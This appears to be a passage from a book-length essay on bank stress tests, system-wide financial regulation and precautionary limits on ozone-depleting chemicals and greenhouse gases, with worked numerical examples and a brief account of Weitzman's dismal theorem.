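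In a boom, few borrowers default and asset prices are high, so the usual measures of risk are often lowest just before the crash. Borio suggests thinking of risk as building up in booms and turning into losses in recessions. If he is right, a bank supervisor who relies on the record of past losses will underestimate the danger most when it is greatest.

Borio and Philip Lowe looked for better warning signs in 34 countries between 1960 and 1999, a period with 38 banking crises. One signal was private credit, as a share of national output, rising more than four percentage points above its trend. This happened in the three years before 79% of the crises, but the signal misclassified about one observation in six. A stricter signal, which also required share prices 40% above trend, caught only 55% of the crises but misclassified far fewer observations. Borio and Lowe chose these thresholds knowing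 when the crises had happened, so the signals would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Even so, they are useful, because a given country has a banking crisis only about once in 35 years.

Borio did not think anyone could predict the timing of a crisis. He proposed using such indicators to judge how likely one was, and stress tests to estimate how much damage it would do. In October 2006, after American house prices had peaked, Crockett's successor at the BIS told supervisors in *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability* that the system-wide view had gained ground but still faced analytical, institutional and political hurdles (Knight, 2006).

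### How a bank stress test works

A supervisor who runs a stress test goes through four steps:

1. Choose a scenario. The Fed's for 2026 was a global recession in which American unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by about 39%, as summarised in Particle.news' *Fed Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Scenarios, Freezes Capital Buffers Until 2027*.
2. Project each bank's losses and income over roughly the next two years.
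3. Subtract the losses from the bank's capital, add the income and compare what remains with the legal minimum.
4. Require enough capital beforehand to keep the bank above the minimum throughout.

Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of assets and $120 billion of capital, or 12%. (Real tests weight assets by risk, which this example ignores.) In the scenario, it loses $18 billion on mortgages, $30 billion on commercial property loans and $12 billion on bonds. It earns $30 billion over the same period, so its capital falls to $90 billion. The Fed assumes that a bank's balance sheet stays the same size, so the bank passes with a ratio of 9%, twice the legal minimum of 4.5%.

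The Fed turns this result into a stress capital buffer, which is the fall in the ratio plus one year of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5%. Here the fall is 3 points, and dividends might add half a point. The bank needs the 4.5% minimum plus a 3.5% buffer, or 8%. The largest banks also face a surcharge because their failure would do more harm. If this bank's surcharge is 2%, it needs 10%, so its 12% is enough. A bank that drops below its total can stay open but faces limits on payments to shareholders and on executives' bonuses, as American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* explains.

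### When two banks sell the same bonds

Now suppose the recession happens and the bank's ratio falls to 9%. Its managers want to get back to 10% so they can pay dividends again. Investors won't buy new shares during a recession, so the bank has to shrink. Its $90 billion of capital can support $900 billion of assets, so it must sell $100 billion. It decides to sell some of its $300 billion of bonds and repay debt with the proceeds.

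Suppose that every $100 billion of sales lowers the price of these bonds by 1%, and for simplicity that the final price applies to all of them, sold or kept. The bank then takes a further loss on its bonds. Each $1 billion of loss reduces the assets it can support by $10 billion. One of those billions has already gone with the loss, so the bank must sell another $9 billion. If $n$ identical banks do this at once and each sells $s$ billion dollars' worth, then

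$$s = 100 + 9\times 300\times\frac{ns}{10{,}000} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{100}{1-0.27n}$$

| | Sales by each bank | Fall in bond price | Capital left in each bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test result | None | None beyond the scenario | $90 billion |
| One bank sells | $137 billion | 1.4% | $86 billion |
| Two banks sell | $217 billion | 4.3% | $77 billion |

With two banks, each loses $43 billion of capital instead of the $30 billion the test projected. With three, the formula gives sales of $526 billion each, but each bank has only $300 billion of bonds. All three would sell every bond they have and still fall short of 10%.

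The test is accurate for any one bank. Because every bank faces the same scenario, it also captures the losses they share, which Borio considers the most important kind. But it omits what the banks do next. Both the omission and its remedy are hard to see from inside one bank. If all the banks stayed at 9% for a while, none would sell and the test's figure would be right. Supervisors therefore want banks to use their buffers in a recession, but the limits on dividends discourage them from doing so.

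### The 2009 test

In early 2009 investors didn't know which American banks were solvent, and hardly anyone would buy their shares. The Fed and other regulators tested the 19 largest, which had about two-thirds of the banking system's assets. On 7 May they published each bank's results, which supervisors had never done before. In the worse of two scenarios, the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion by the end of 2010. Ten needed more capital, $75 billion in all, nearly half of it for Bank of America.

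The regulators set the shortfalls in dollars. A bank that needs a higher ratio can reach it by cutting its lending or selling assets, as the two banks above did, but a bank told to raise $34 billion has to raise the full amount. The Treasury promised to provide the money if investors wouldn't. Nine of the ten banks raised what they needed without the Treasury's help, mostly within weeks, and only the car lender GMAC needed more government money.

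Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, later found from share prices that investors had mostly worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Prices responded to the size of each shortfall, so the test gave investors new information. It is hard to say how much of the recovery in confidence came from this information and how much from the Treasury's promise, since the two arrived together.

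The scenario was not especially severe. It assumed unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009, and the actual average was 9.3%. But the assumed loan losses were higher than American banks had suffered even in the 1930s, and this probably did more than the scenario to make the results believable.

Stress tests can fail by leaving out an important risk, as a European test did in 2011. Regulators published results for 90 banks that July, in the middle of a crisis over government debt, but the test did not include a default by any government. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed easily. It needed a rescue in October, largely because it had lent heavily to governments and could no longer renew its short-term borrowing.

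### Buffers that rise and fall

The stress capital buffer, which the Fed introduced in 2020, differs from bank to bank, while the countercyclical buffer applies to all banks and changes over time. Regulators raise the countercyclical buffer in a boom and release it in a downturn, so that banks can absorb more losses before they need to cut lending. This applies Crockett's advice to build up defences in good years, because "we may not know exactly when the rainy day will come".

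The international guideline uses the credit signal that Borio and Lowe tested. The suggested buffer is zero when private credit is less than two percentage points above its trend. It rises in a straight line to 2.5% at ten points above trend, so it is 1.25% at six points. Regulators may depart from the guideline, and they usually do.

When the pandemic arrived in March 2020, the Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero within days and said this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. By 2023 it had raised the buffer to 2%. The Fed has had the same power since 2016 but has kept its buffer at zero throughout, so it has had nothing to release in a downturn.

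### Silicon Valley Bank and the wrong scenario

A stress test depends on its designers choosing the right kind of shock. For over a decade, the Fed's main scenarios resembled 2008, with soaring unemployment, falling property prices, and interest rates dropping towards zero. But in 2022 the Fed began raising rates to control inflation, and within a year it had taken them from near zero to more than 4.5%.

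Silicon Valley Bank had taken in large deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value because new ones pay more. The bank planned to hold $91 billion of its bonds until they matured, and accounting rules let it ignore changes in their market price. By the end of 2022, those bonds had lost about $15 billion in value, nearly as much as the $16 billion of shareholders' equity on the bank's books, but its official capital ratio was still about 12%.

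On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for another $100 billion by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank. Insurance covered only about 6% of its deposits, and many of the depositors were start-ups with the same investors, who told them all to withdraw their money. Signature Bank failed two days after the closure, and the government guaranteed every deposit at both banks to stop the panic from spreading. First Republic failed in May.

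Silicon Valley Bank had grown so fast that its first Fed stress test was not due until 2024. An earlier test would not have helped, because interest rates fell in the scenario for 2022, which would have made the bank's bonds more valuable.

The right calculation would have been easy. The bonds had an average duration of about six years, so their value would fall by about 6% for each percentage point that rates rose. A rise of three points would therefore reduce the value of the bank's $91 billion of bonds by about 18%, or $16 billion, enough to wipe out its equity. The same calculation would have shown losses at other banks. The FDIC estimated that American banks together had $620 billion of unrecognised losses on their bonds at the end of 2022, and published the figure before the run.

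Defenders of stress tests reasonably reply that capital absorbs losses whatever causes them. No scenario before 2020 involved a pandemic, but the capital banks had built up for a hypothetical property crash was available when the pandemic came. This protection depends on the accounts recording the losses. The loss on Silicon Valley Bank's bonds never showed up in its official capital ratio, so a higher capital requirement might have helped less than an accurate valuation of the bonds. Regulators would do better to run several different scenarios, including some they don't use to set capital requirements. The Fed did some of this in 2024, when it examined how large banks would cope with a sudden rise in the cost of deposits and with the failure of five large hedge funds.

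### Banks that know the test

Banks have long complained that the Fed's stress test relies on a secret formula, has expensive consequences, and produces results that vary widely from year to year. The banks' combined capital ratio fell by 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test and by 1.8 in the 2025 test, partly because the 2025 scenario was milder. In December 2024, just after the Fed announced that it would change the test, bank trade groups sued it. In October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish its models and to take comments on them and on the scenarios every year.

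In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) gives ten reasons for voting against the proposals. His most serious objection is that banks will design their business around the published models. Suppose a model assumes a 10% loss on all commercial property loans, and a bank's own analysts expect 20% on half-empty offices and 4% on warehouses. The office loans pay more interest but require no more capital than the warehouse loans, so the bank has a reason to make more of them. Other banks can read the same model and do the same, leaving the system with a large shared exposure that the test rates as ordinary. Before 2008, banks exploited the credit rating agencies' published methods in much the same way.

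Barr also warns of a "model monoculture", in which banks stop doing their own analysis and manage themselves by the Fed's. He expects the comments to push the models toward lower projected losses, since a bank will object to a model that overstates its losses but not to one that understates them. The Fed had already proposed some changes to its models for credit, market and operational losses, which Barr says would have raised projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 test by about $115 billion. The Fed expected a new model of banks' income to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubts the offset will last, because the model relies on estimates that the banks supply.

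The case for disclosure is somewhat stronger than Barr allows. A secret model can be wrong for years without anyone outside noticing, and an agency that sets a binding requirement by formula would normally have to publish the formula. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* counts only five comments in the first round, and the final scenarios were much like the proposed ones. Banks will probably comment more once the results affect their capital again.

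The weak point is publishing the models and the scenarios together, because a bank that more or less knows both can work out its result beforehand and adjust. If it knows only the model, it still has to prepare for several kinds of trouble.

Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reports that Barr would rather stop tying capital requirements directly to stress test results. Banks would then lose most of their reason to game the test, and supervisors could make it as unusual and severe as they liked. But a bank could ignore a bad result unless a supervisor insisted on a response. By Barr's count, such formal demands to the largest banks fell by roughly half between 2024 and the end of 2025.

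### American tests after the 2026 changes

The Fed adopted the changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr against (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will now take public comment each year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks, and the more damaging one will count, which is an improvement on a single scenario.

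The Fed will also average each bank's results over two years when it sets the buffer. 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese report on the vote, gives 2028 as the starting date and adds that the Fed expects requirements to vary about half as much from year to year, with no material change in their overall level. The halving is what simple arithmetic predicts. If $x_t$ is the result in year $t$, the average moves from one year to the next by

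$$\frac{x_t+x_{t-1}}{2}-\frac{x_{t-1}+x_{t-2}}{2}=\frac{x_t-x_{t-2}}{2}$$

If stress-test results vary independently around a stable level, averaging two years of results halves the typical annual change in a bank's buffer. But averaging smooths real changes in risk just as much. If a bank takes on risk that raises its result from 3% to 5%, its buffer rises to only 4% in the first year. A year's delay is long for a bank growing as fast as Silicon Valley Bank did.

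While the Fed was rewriting the rules, it stopped using new stress test results to set capital requirements. In February 2026 it voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on its models. Barr dissented because the buffers would no longer reflect what was on the banks' books. The Fed still ran the 2026 test, and *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the projected fall in the banks' combined capital was smaller than in any year since 2020. Banks then paid out record sums to their shareholders. The smaller projected fall may mean that banks have become safer. But Barr had called the scenario one of the less stressful that the Fed has used, and after years without a recession, recent losses would look low even if banks were no safer.

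American regulators have loosened several rules, including the stress test. Barr, who opposes the changes, estimates that those made or proposed by June 2026 would cut the capital required of the eight largest banks by 6%, or $60 billion, which he compares to buying less insurance. His colleagues think the earlier requirements held back lending for little gain in safety. A $60 billion cut would not by itself make sound banks weak, but the timing fits the pattern Crockett and Borio described, in which defences are weakened when measured risk is low.

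### The evidence on effects

In *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Lisa Cook (2026), another Fed governor, credits the tests with making large banks more resilient since 2009 and with letting supervisors raise weaknesses with a bank early. The largest banks' capital ratio has more than doubled since 2009, but new international capital rules arrived in the same years, so nobody can say exactly how much of the increase is due to stress tests.

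There is better evidence on the effects of bank capital. Barr cites a study by Boyarchenko, Giannone and Kovner in which an extra percentage point of bank capital is associated with worst-case growth about one point higher over the following year. He also cites Jordà and colleagues, who found, using well over a century of data from rich countries, that economies recovered faster from a crisis when their banks had entered it with more capital. The same researchers found that more capital did not make a crisis less likely, which weakens the case for buffers as prevention but is consistent with the argument that they limit the damage.

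The pandemic was a weaker test of large banks than it seems. They kept lending in 2020 and none failed, but the government was supporting households and businesses on an enormous scale, and the Fed was buying trillions of dollars of bonds. Barr himself credits both the banks' capital and the government's intervention with preventing a crisis.

The tests also have drawbacks. Cortés and colleagues found that the American banks most affected by them moved small-business lending away from riskier places and charged more for small loans. Total credit did not fall, because smaller banks took over much of the lending. This is reassuring for borrowers but less so for supervisors, because some of the risk has moved to lenders that the test does not cover.

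### The Bank of England's test of banks and non-banks

Much of the selling in a modern panic comes from outside the banks, so a stress test of banks alone would miss it. In September 2022, British pension schemes had to sell government bonds to meet demands for collateral. The sales pushed prices down, which led to more demands, until the Bank of England began buying bonds.

The following year the Bank began its system-wide exploratory scenario, with around 50 participants, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and clearing houses. It tested a sudden market shock lasting about ten days, worse than anything in recent years. Each firm worked out how much cash it would need, what it would sell and who it would ask for a loan. The Bank added up the answers, estimated how the combined sales would move prices, and took the resulting worse conditions back to the firms. This is the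 same calculation as for the two banks with the same bonds, except that the firms themselves said how they would behave.

The results, published in November 2024, showed that some funds planned to borrow more from banks against their bonds than the banks intended to lend in such a market. No single firm could have found this mismatch. The Bank also concluded that trading in sterling corporate bonds would nearly stop, while the government bond market would keep functioning, partly because pension schemes had strengthened their buffers after 2022.

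The exercise was voluntary and slow, taking about 17 months to study a ten-day scenario. It produced no pass marks or capital requirements, and firms may behave worse in a panic than they say they will. But it covers what the American test leaves out, and in December 2025 the Bank started a second exercise, on private equity and private credit.

Britain has also relaxed its ordinary bank tests somewhat, with the Bank of England now running the full version every two years instead of annually. The 2025 test assumed that unemployment rose to 8.5%, house prices fell by 28% and the Bank's interest rate rose to 8%. It would therefore have exposed a British bank as vulnerable to rising rates as Silicon Valley Bank was. The seven largest lenders' combined capital ratio fell from 14.5% to 11% in the test, and all seven passed. On the day it published the results, the Bank lowered its benchmark for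 system-wide capital needs by one percentage point.

### System-wide in name

After 2008, regulators worldwide adopted Crockett's vocabulary. Kress and Zhang, law professors and former Fed lawyers, argue in *The Macroprudential Myth* (2024) that regulators adopted much less of the substance. They describe most of the new rules as larger versions of the old ones. Higher capital requirements still treat a bank mainly as a separate institution. Rules that make each bank hold assets it can sell quickly protect that bank, possibly at the expense of the system, because every bank wants to hoard those assets in a panic. Kress and Zhang classify the surcharge on the largest banks and the countercyclical buffer as intermediate rules that are almost system-wide.

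They accept only a few reforms as the real thing. One limits how much a large bank can lend to any single counterparty, so that one failure is less likely to bring down the next bank. Another moves many financial contracts to clearing houses, which stand between the two sides and pay if either defaults. (This also makes the clearing house a shared component, whose own failure would be very bad.)

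Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in March 2021, is one of their examples of what the old approach misses. Several banks had lent it money to bet on the same few shares, and none knew how much the others had lent. When the shares fell, the banks rushed to sell them and together lost more than $10 billion. Each bank's supervisor could have found that bank's loan, but the danger came from the banks' combined lending.

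Kress and Zhang say the reforms made the system safer, and they don't want to scrap what exists. They also recognise why regulators have not gone further. Modelling how hundreds of firms would respond to each other takes data that nobody collects in one place, the right moment to raise a countercyclical buffer is hard to judge, and banks can challenge new requirements in court. A crude feedback model could also be wrong in ways that a simple test is not. In the two-bank example, the banks could manage their losses if the price was assumed to fall by 1% for each $100 billion of sales. If the assumed fall was 2%, both would sell all their bonds and still fall short.

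Barr defends the main American stress test, but he agrees with its critics that it leaves out the contagion that would follow if several large banks got into trouble together. He argues that the Fed makes up for this by choosing cautious assumptions about everything else. That is a reasonable way to handle an effect nobody can measure well, but it works only while the assumptions stay cautious, and he thinks the Fed has been making several of them less cautious.

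## Setting climate and ozone limits before the damage is seen

Regulators can't compare failed ozone layers or climates with ones that survived, because there is only one of each. Bank supervisors can make that comparison, having seen thousands of banks fail. Damage to the ozone layer and the climate is also slow to repair. Some of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that destroy ozone last about a century in the air, so half of what people had released would still be there 70 years after emissions stopped. Much of the carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil will last far longer. If regulators waited for the failure before setting limits, several generations could not undo the damage.

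### What scientists use in place of accidents

Climate scientists rely on physical theory, evidence from past climates, models checked against observed warming, and studies of what caused recent extreme weather, because they have no record of other planets whose outcomes they could count.

The theory starts with a laboratory measurement. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation that the Earth would otherwise lose to space, and doubling its concentration traps about 3.9 watts per square metre. On its own this would warm the surface by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. If each degree of warming causes a further $f$ degrees, the total is

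$$\Delta T = 1.2\,(1+f+f^2+\dots) = \frac{1.2}{1-f}$$

This is the same sum as for a chain of failures. With $f = 0.6$ it gives 3°C, the best estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Raising $f$ changes the warming more than lowering it by the same amount. The warming is 2°C if $f$ is 0.4 and 6°C if it is 0.8, so very high warming is hard to rule out from theory alone.

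Past climates help estimate how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. About 20,000 years ago, in the last ice age, the Earth was around 6°C colder than today. Large ice sheets reflected sunlight and the air held less carbon dioxide and methane, which together reduced heating by roughly 8 watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, so the same ratio gives a warming of $6 \times 3.9/8$, or about 2.9°C. If doubling caused 6°C of warming, the ice age should have been about 12°C colder than today, which the fossil and ice-core evidence doesn't support. The calculation is rough because the climate may respond somewhat differently to cooling than to warming.

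Sherwood and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, combined evidence from theory, past climates and warming since the nineteenth century. They estimated a two-thirds probability that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by between 2.6°C and 3.9°C. Although there is only one Earth to study, combining the evidence helps because the errors are mostly independent, since a mistake in reading fossil shells has little to do with a mistake in cloud physics.

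Another check is to compare old climate model forecasts with the warming that followed. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 forecasts of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the observed warming. Several others had the physics about right but assumed the wrong emissions, and after correcting for that, 14 of the 17 matched. This is good evidence for the models because the forecasters could not have fitted them to future temperatures. It is weaker than the same result from 17 independent tests, though, because all the forecasts were about the same planet over overlapping decades.

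Attribution studies are the closest climate equivalent to an accident investigation. Researchers simulate the present climate many times, do the same for a climate without human emissions, and count how often each produces a given extreme. If a heatwave has a 1-in-50 chance each year now and would have had a 1-in-500 chance otherwise, emissions have made it ten times as likely. Stott, Stone and Allen applied this method in 2004 to the 2003 European heatwave and concluded that human influence had very probably at least doubled the risk. The method works well for heat but much less well for small, violent storms, which global models barely represent. It also produces results only after people have suffered the harm.

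The same evidence lets governments convert a temperature limit into a limit on total carbon dioxide emissions. The IPCC estimates that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. Another half a degree of warming would therefore take about 1.1 trillion tonnes, or 26 years of emissions at the present 42 billion tonnes a year. The likely range puts it between 19 and 44 years, a wide range but one that governments can still plan with.

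### The ozone hypothesis

Ozone in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, a chronology of the affair, dates the first fears for it to 1970 and 1971, when critics of supersonic airliners worried about their exhaust. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified a larger threat. CFCs were popular in spray cans and refrigerators because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, nothing in the lower air removes them, and they drift up until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine:

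$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can react with ozone again. One atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound.

Molina and Rowland had laboratory reaction rates and an estimate of how much CFC was building up, but they had not measured any ozone loss. That December they called for a ban on CFCs in aerosols, as IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) recounts. The United States banned them as propellants in 1978, and the European Community agreed on voluntary production limits in 1979. These cuts were relatively cheap because spray cans could use other gases or a pump. Other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its 1974 level.

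Meanwhile, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of how much of the ozone layer CFCs would eventually destroy, from about 16% in 1979 to 2% to 4% by 1984. A regulator who relied on the latest estimate would have had good reason to be less concerned.

In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. Nobody had predicted an ozone hole. The models left out reactions that turn harmless chlorine compounds into destructive ones on the surfaces of ice clouds, which form in the extreme cold of the polar winter. The theory had correctly identified chlorine as the cause of ozone loss, but it was badly wrong about where, when and how fast the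 loss would occur.

### A treaty that countries could tighten

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze CFC consumption in richer countries at the 1986 level and then cut it in half by the end of the 1990s. The parties soon went further:

| Agreement | Limit on CFC consumption in richer countries, as a share of 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from 1989, 80% from 1993, 50% from 1998 |
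| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists three more rounds of changes, the last in Beijing in 1999, which came from a schedule written into the treaty. Under *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the parties must reassess their limits at least every four years from 1990, and must appoint expert panels at least a year before each reassessment. They can then tighten the limits on chemicals already on the list through a decision that binds every party without ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which countries must ratify.

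The treaty also made it expensive to stay out. Members had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, so a country that refused to join lost both suppliers and customers. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person got ten extra years to comply, and a fund helps pay for their new equipment. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund over the next three years, and that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. Every country has ratified the treaty.

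Trial and error continued after the limits were set. The first replacements, HCFCs, damaged ozone less but still had to be phased out, by 2030 in richer countries. The next, HFCs, do not destroy ozone but are very strong greenhouse gases, so the parties agreed to reduce them in the 2016 Kigali Amendment. *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) cites an estimate that this will avoid 0.3°C to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Regulators had time to correct both mistakes because neither was nearly as bad as the original problem.

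### Foresight, warning and luck

IGSD, an environmental law institute, calls the protection of the ozone layer a "spectacular application" of the precautionary principle. But Farman, writing in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* three years after the treaty, credited the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

There is a decent case that the Montreal Protocol showed foresight. Its preamble refers to "precautionary measures", and governments signed it in September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Aircraft were still flying through the hole that month to measure its chlorine. No government had a count of skin cancers that it could trace to CFCs.

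But serious international limits came only in 1987, 13 years after the hypothesis and after the hole had been found. They were also too weak, since chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising under them. Mégie (2006) argues that stricter, earlier rules would have prevented the problem or shortened it at modest extra cost. The world was also lucky that industry built its products on chlorine. Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry could have used bromine instead, which is far more destructive, atom for atom. He thought the world would then have faced an ozone hole everywhere, in every season, in the 1970s, before anyone knew what to look for.

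The Montreal Protocol was mostly a response to a warning, but earlier work made the response fast. When Farman's measurements of the ozone hole appeared, chemists already had a 1974 hypothesis that pointed to chlorine, and governments had signed a framework convention on ozone two months before. Negotiators needed only two more years to agree on the protocol. The hole resembled a precursor at a nuclear plant, in that it had hurt hardly anyone and was a step toward serious harm that scientists already partly understood. Without the 1974 hypothesis, it would have been a puzzling measurement from a remote research station.

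### Evidence that the ozone layer is recovering

The chemicals are the easiest thing to measure. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization, reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole formed.

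Ozone itself varies much more with the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, with a peak shortfall of 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, reported in November that the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. An unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind around Antarctica, had kept a larger area cold enough for the ice clouds. The chemicals barely changed between the two years, so the size of a single hole is almost no evidence of whether the treaty is working. NOAA's comparison with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000 is more useful. The 2026 hole averaged 9.6 million square miles, and at those levels it could have been one to two million square miles larger.

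Even two decades of ozone measurements can mislead. He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Antarctic ozone trends from 1979 to 2023*, found that September ozone rose by 1.5 Dobson units a year from 2001 to 2019. (A hundred Dobson units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick.) When they included 2020 to 2023, the September trend fell to about zero, and the trend in the annual average fell from 0.5 to −0.4 units a year. They attribute the low ozone of those four years largely to cold and unusual air circulation. Someone with only the ozone record might have concluded in 2019 that the treaty was working and in 2023 that it had stopped working.

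In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern instead of a single trend. A fall in ozone-depleting chemicals should raise ozone at particular heights and in particular months, and weather and greenhouse gases have different effects. They simulated each cause separately and compared the results with satellite measurements. MIT News quotes Susan Solomon as concluding, with 95% confidence, that the hole is recovering. The match was strongest in measurements up to 2018, before the run of large holes that began in 2020. Recovery is still a safe conclusion, because measurements of the chemicals and well-tested chemistry support it as well as the ozone trend.

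Under current policies, WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. These dates come from the 2022 assessment, and the full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris and leaks of chemicals still legally used as industrial ingredients could together delay recovery by up to a decade.

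The harm avoided by limiting CFCs appears only in simulations. Newman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that if CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. No observation can test this estimate, but it comes from models that reproduce the observed losses reasonably well.

Compliance with the limits also has to be checked by measuring the air, because countries report their own production. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues found that one CFC had been declining more slowly since 2012, which implied that somebody was making it illegally. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase in emissions to eastern China, and emissions fell once this became public. The air now also contains more HFC-23, a by-product of making other chemicals, than countries' reports can explain. At their November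 2026 meeting the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data, but they could not agree on terms for new monitoring stations. According to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), WMO warns that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

### The Paris cycle of pledges and stocktakes

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments aim to hold warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country decides how much to contribute, and every five years it submits a new pledge, which should be stronger than its last. Two years before those pledges are due, all the countries together assess how much progress the existing pledges would make toward the temperature goals.

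The first stocktake, which ended in Dubai in December 2023, found that countries were not on track. If they carried out every pledge in full, the world would warm by 2.1°C to 2.8°C, compared with about 4°C in some projections from before the agreement. Limiting warming to 1.5°C required cutting emissions 43% from 2019 levels by 2030, but the pledges added up to a cut of about 2%. The governments called for a transition away from fossil fuels and a tripling of renewable power capacity by 2030.

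New pledges under the Paris Agreement were due on 10 February 2025, and only about 13 of 195 parties met the deadline. Roughly 120 had submitted one by the end of that year's climate conference in Brazil. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected warming of 2.3°C to 2.5°C if countries kept all their pledges and 2.8°C under existing policies. Both figures were about 0.3°C lower than a year before, but a third of that improvement came from changes in method. The programme also expected the United States' withdrawal from the agreement, which took effect on 27 January 2026, to cancel another 0.1°C of the improvement. The agreement's second stocktake ends in 2028.

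Under the Paris Agreement, a country that submits a weak pledge or misses its target faces no penalty. The agreement's compliance committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", and it has no say over how ambitious a pledge is. Publicity alone achieves little because most of the benefit of cutting a country's emissions goes to other countries. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs a country $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide. If 2% of that damage would fall on the country, it pays $50 and gains $4, while other countries gain $196. A stocktake can embarrass its government but does not change these amounts.

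The Montreal Protocol changed that calculation with its trade bans and its fund. CFCs were also easier to limit than greenhouse gases because a few dozen companies made them, substitutes turned out to be affordable, and the world economy could manage without them. Governments could not refuse to trade in oil or steel with every country that has a weak climate policy. The European Union has taken a small step in that direction by charging for the carbon emitted in making certain goods imported since January 2026.

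The Paris review has still been worth having. It forces governments to state numbers that others can add up, and expected warming has fallen a lot since 2015. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the agreement, because solar panels and batteries became much cheaper in the same years and would have displaced some coal anyway.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists normally choose a limit by comparing the cost of cutting emissions with the expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that for climate this sum may have no finite value, a result he called the dismal theorem.

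A simplified version needs only two assumptions. Measure damage $x$ so that the smallest is 1, and let the chance of damage greater than $x$ fall as $x^{-a}$. This is the same fat-tailed curve that describes the losses from nuclear accidents. Then let the badness of the damage grow as $x^b$, where $b$ above 1 means that losing twice as much is more than twice as bad. Counting only damage up to some ceiling $X$, the expected harm is

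$$\int_1^X x^b\, a\, x^{-a-1}\,dx = \frac{a\left(X^{\,b-a}-1\right)}{b-a}$$

If $b$ equals $a$, the answer is $a \ln X$ instead. With $a = 3$, the ceiling has these effects:

| How badness grows | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 2$ | 2.7 | 2.97 | 2.997 |
| $b = 3$ | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| $b = 4$ | 27 | 297 | 2,997 |

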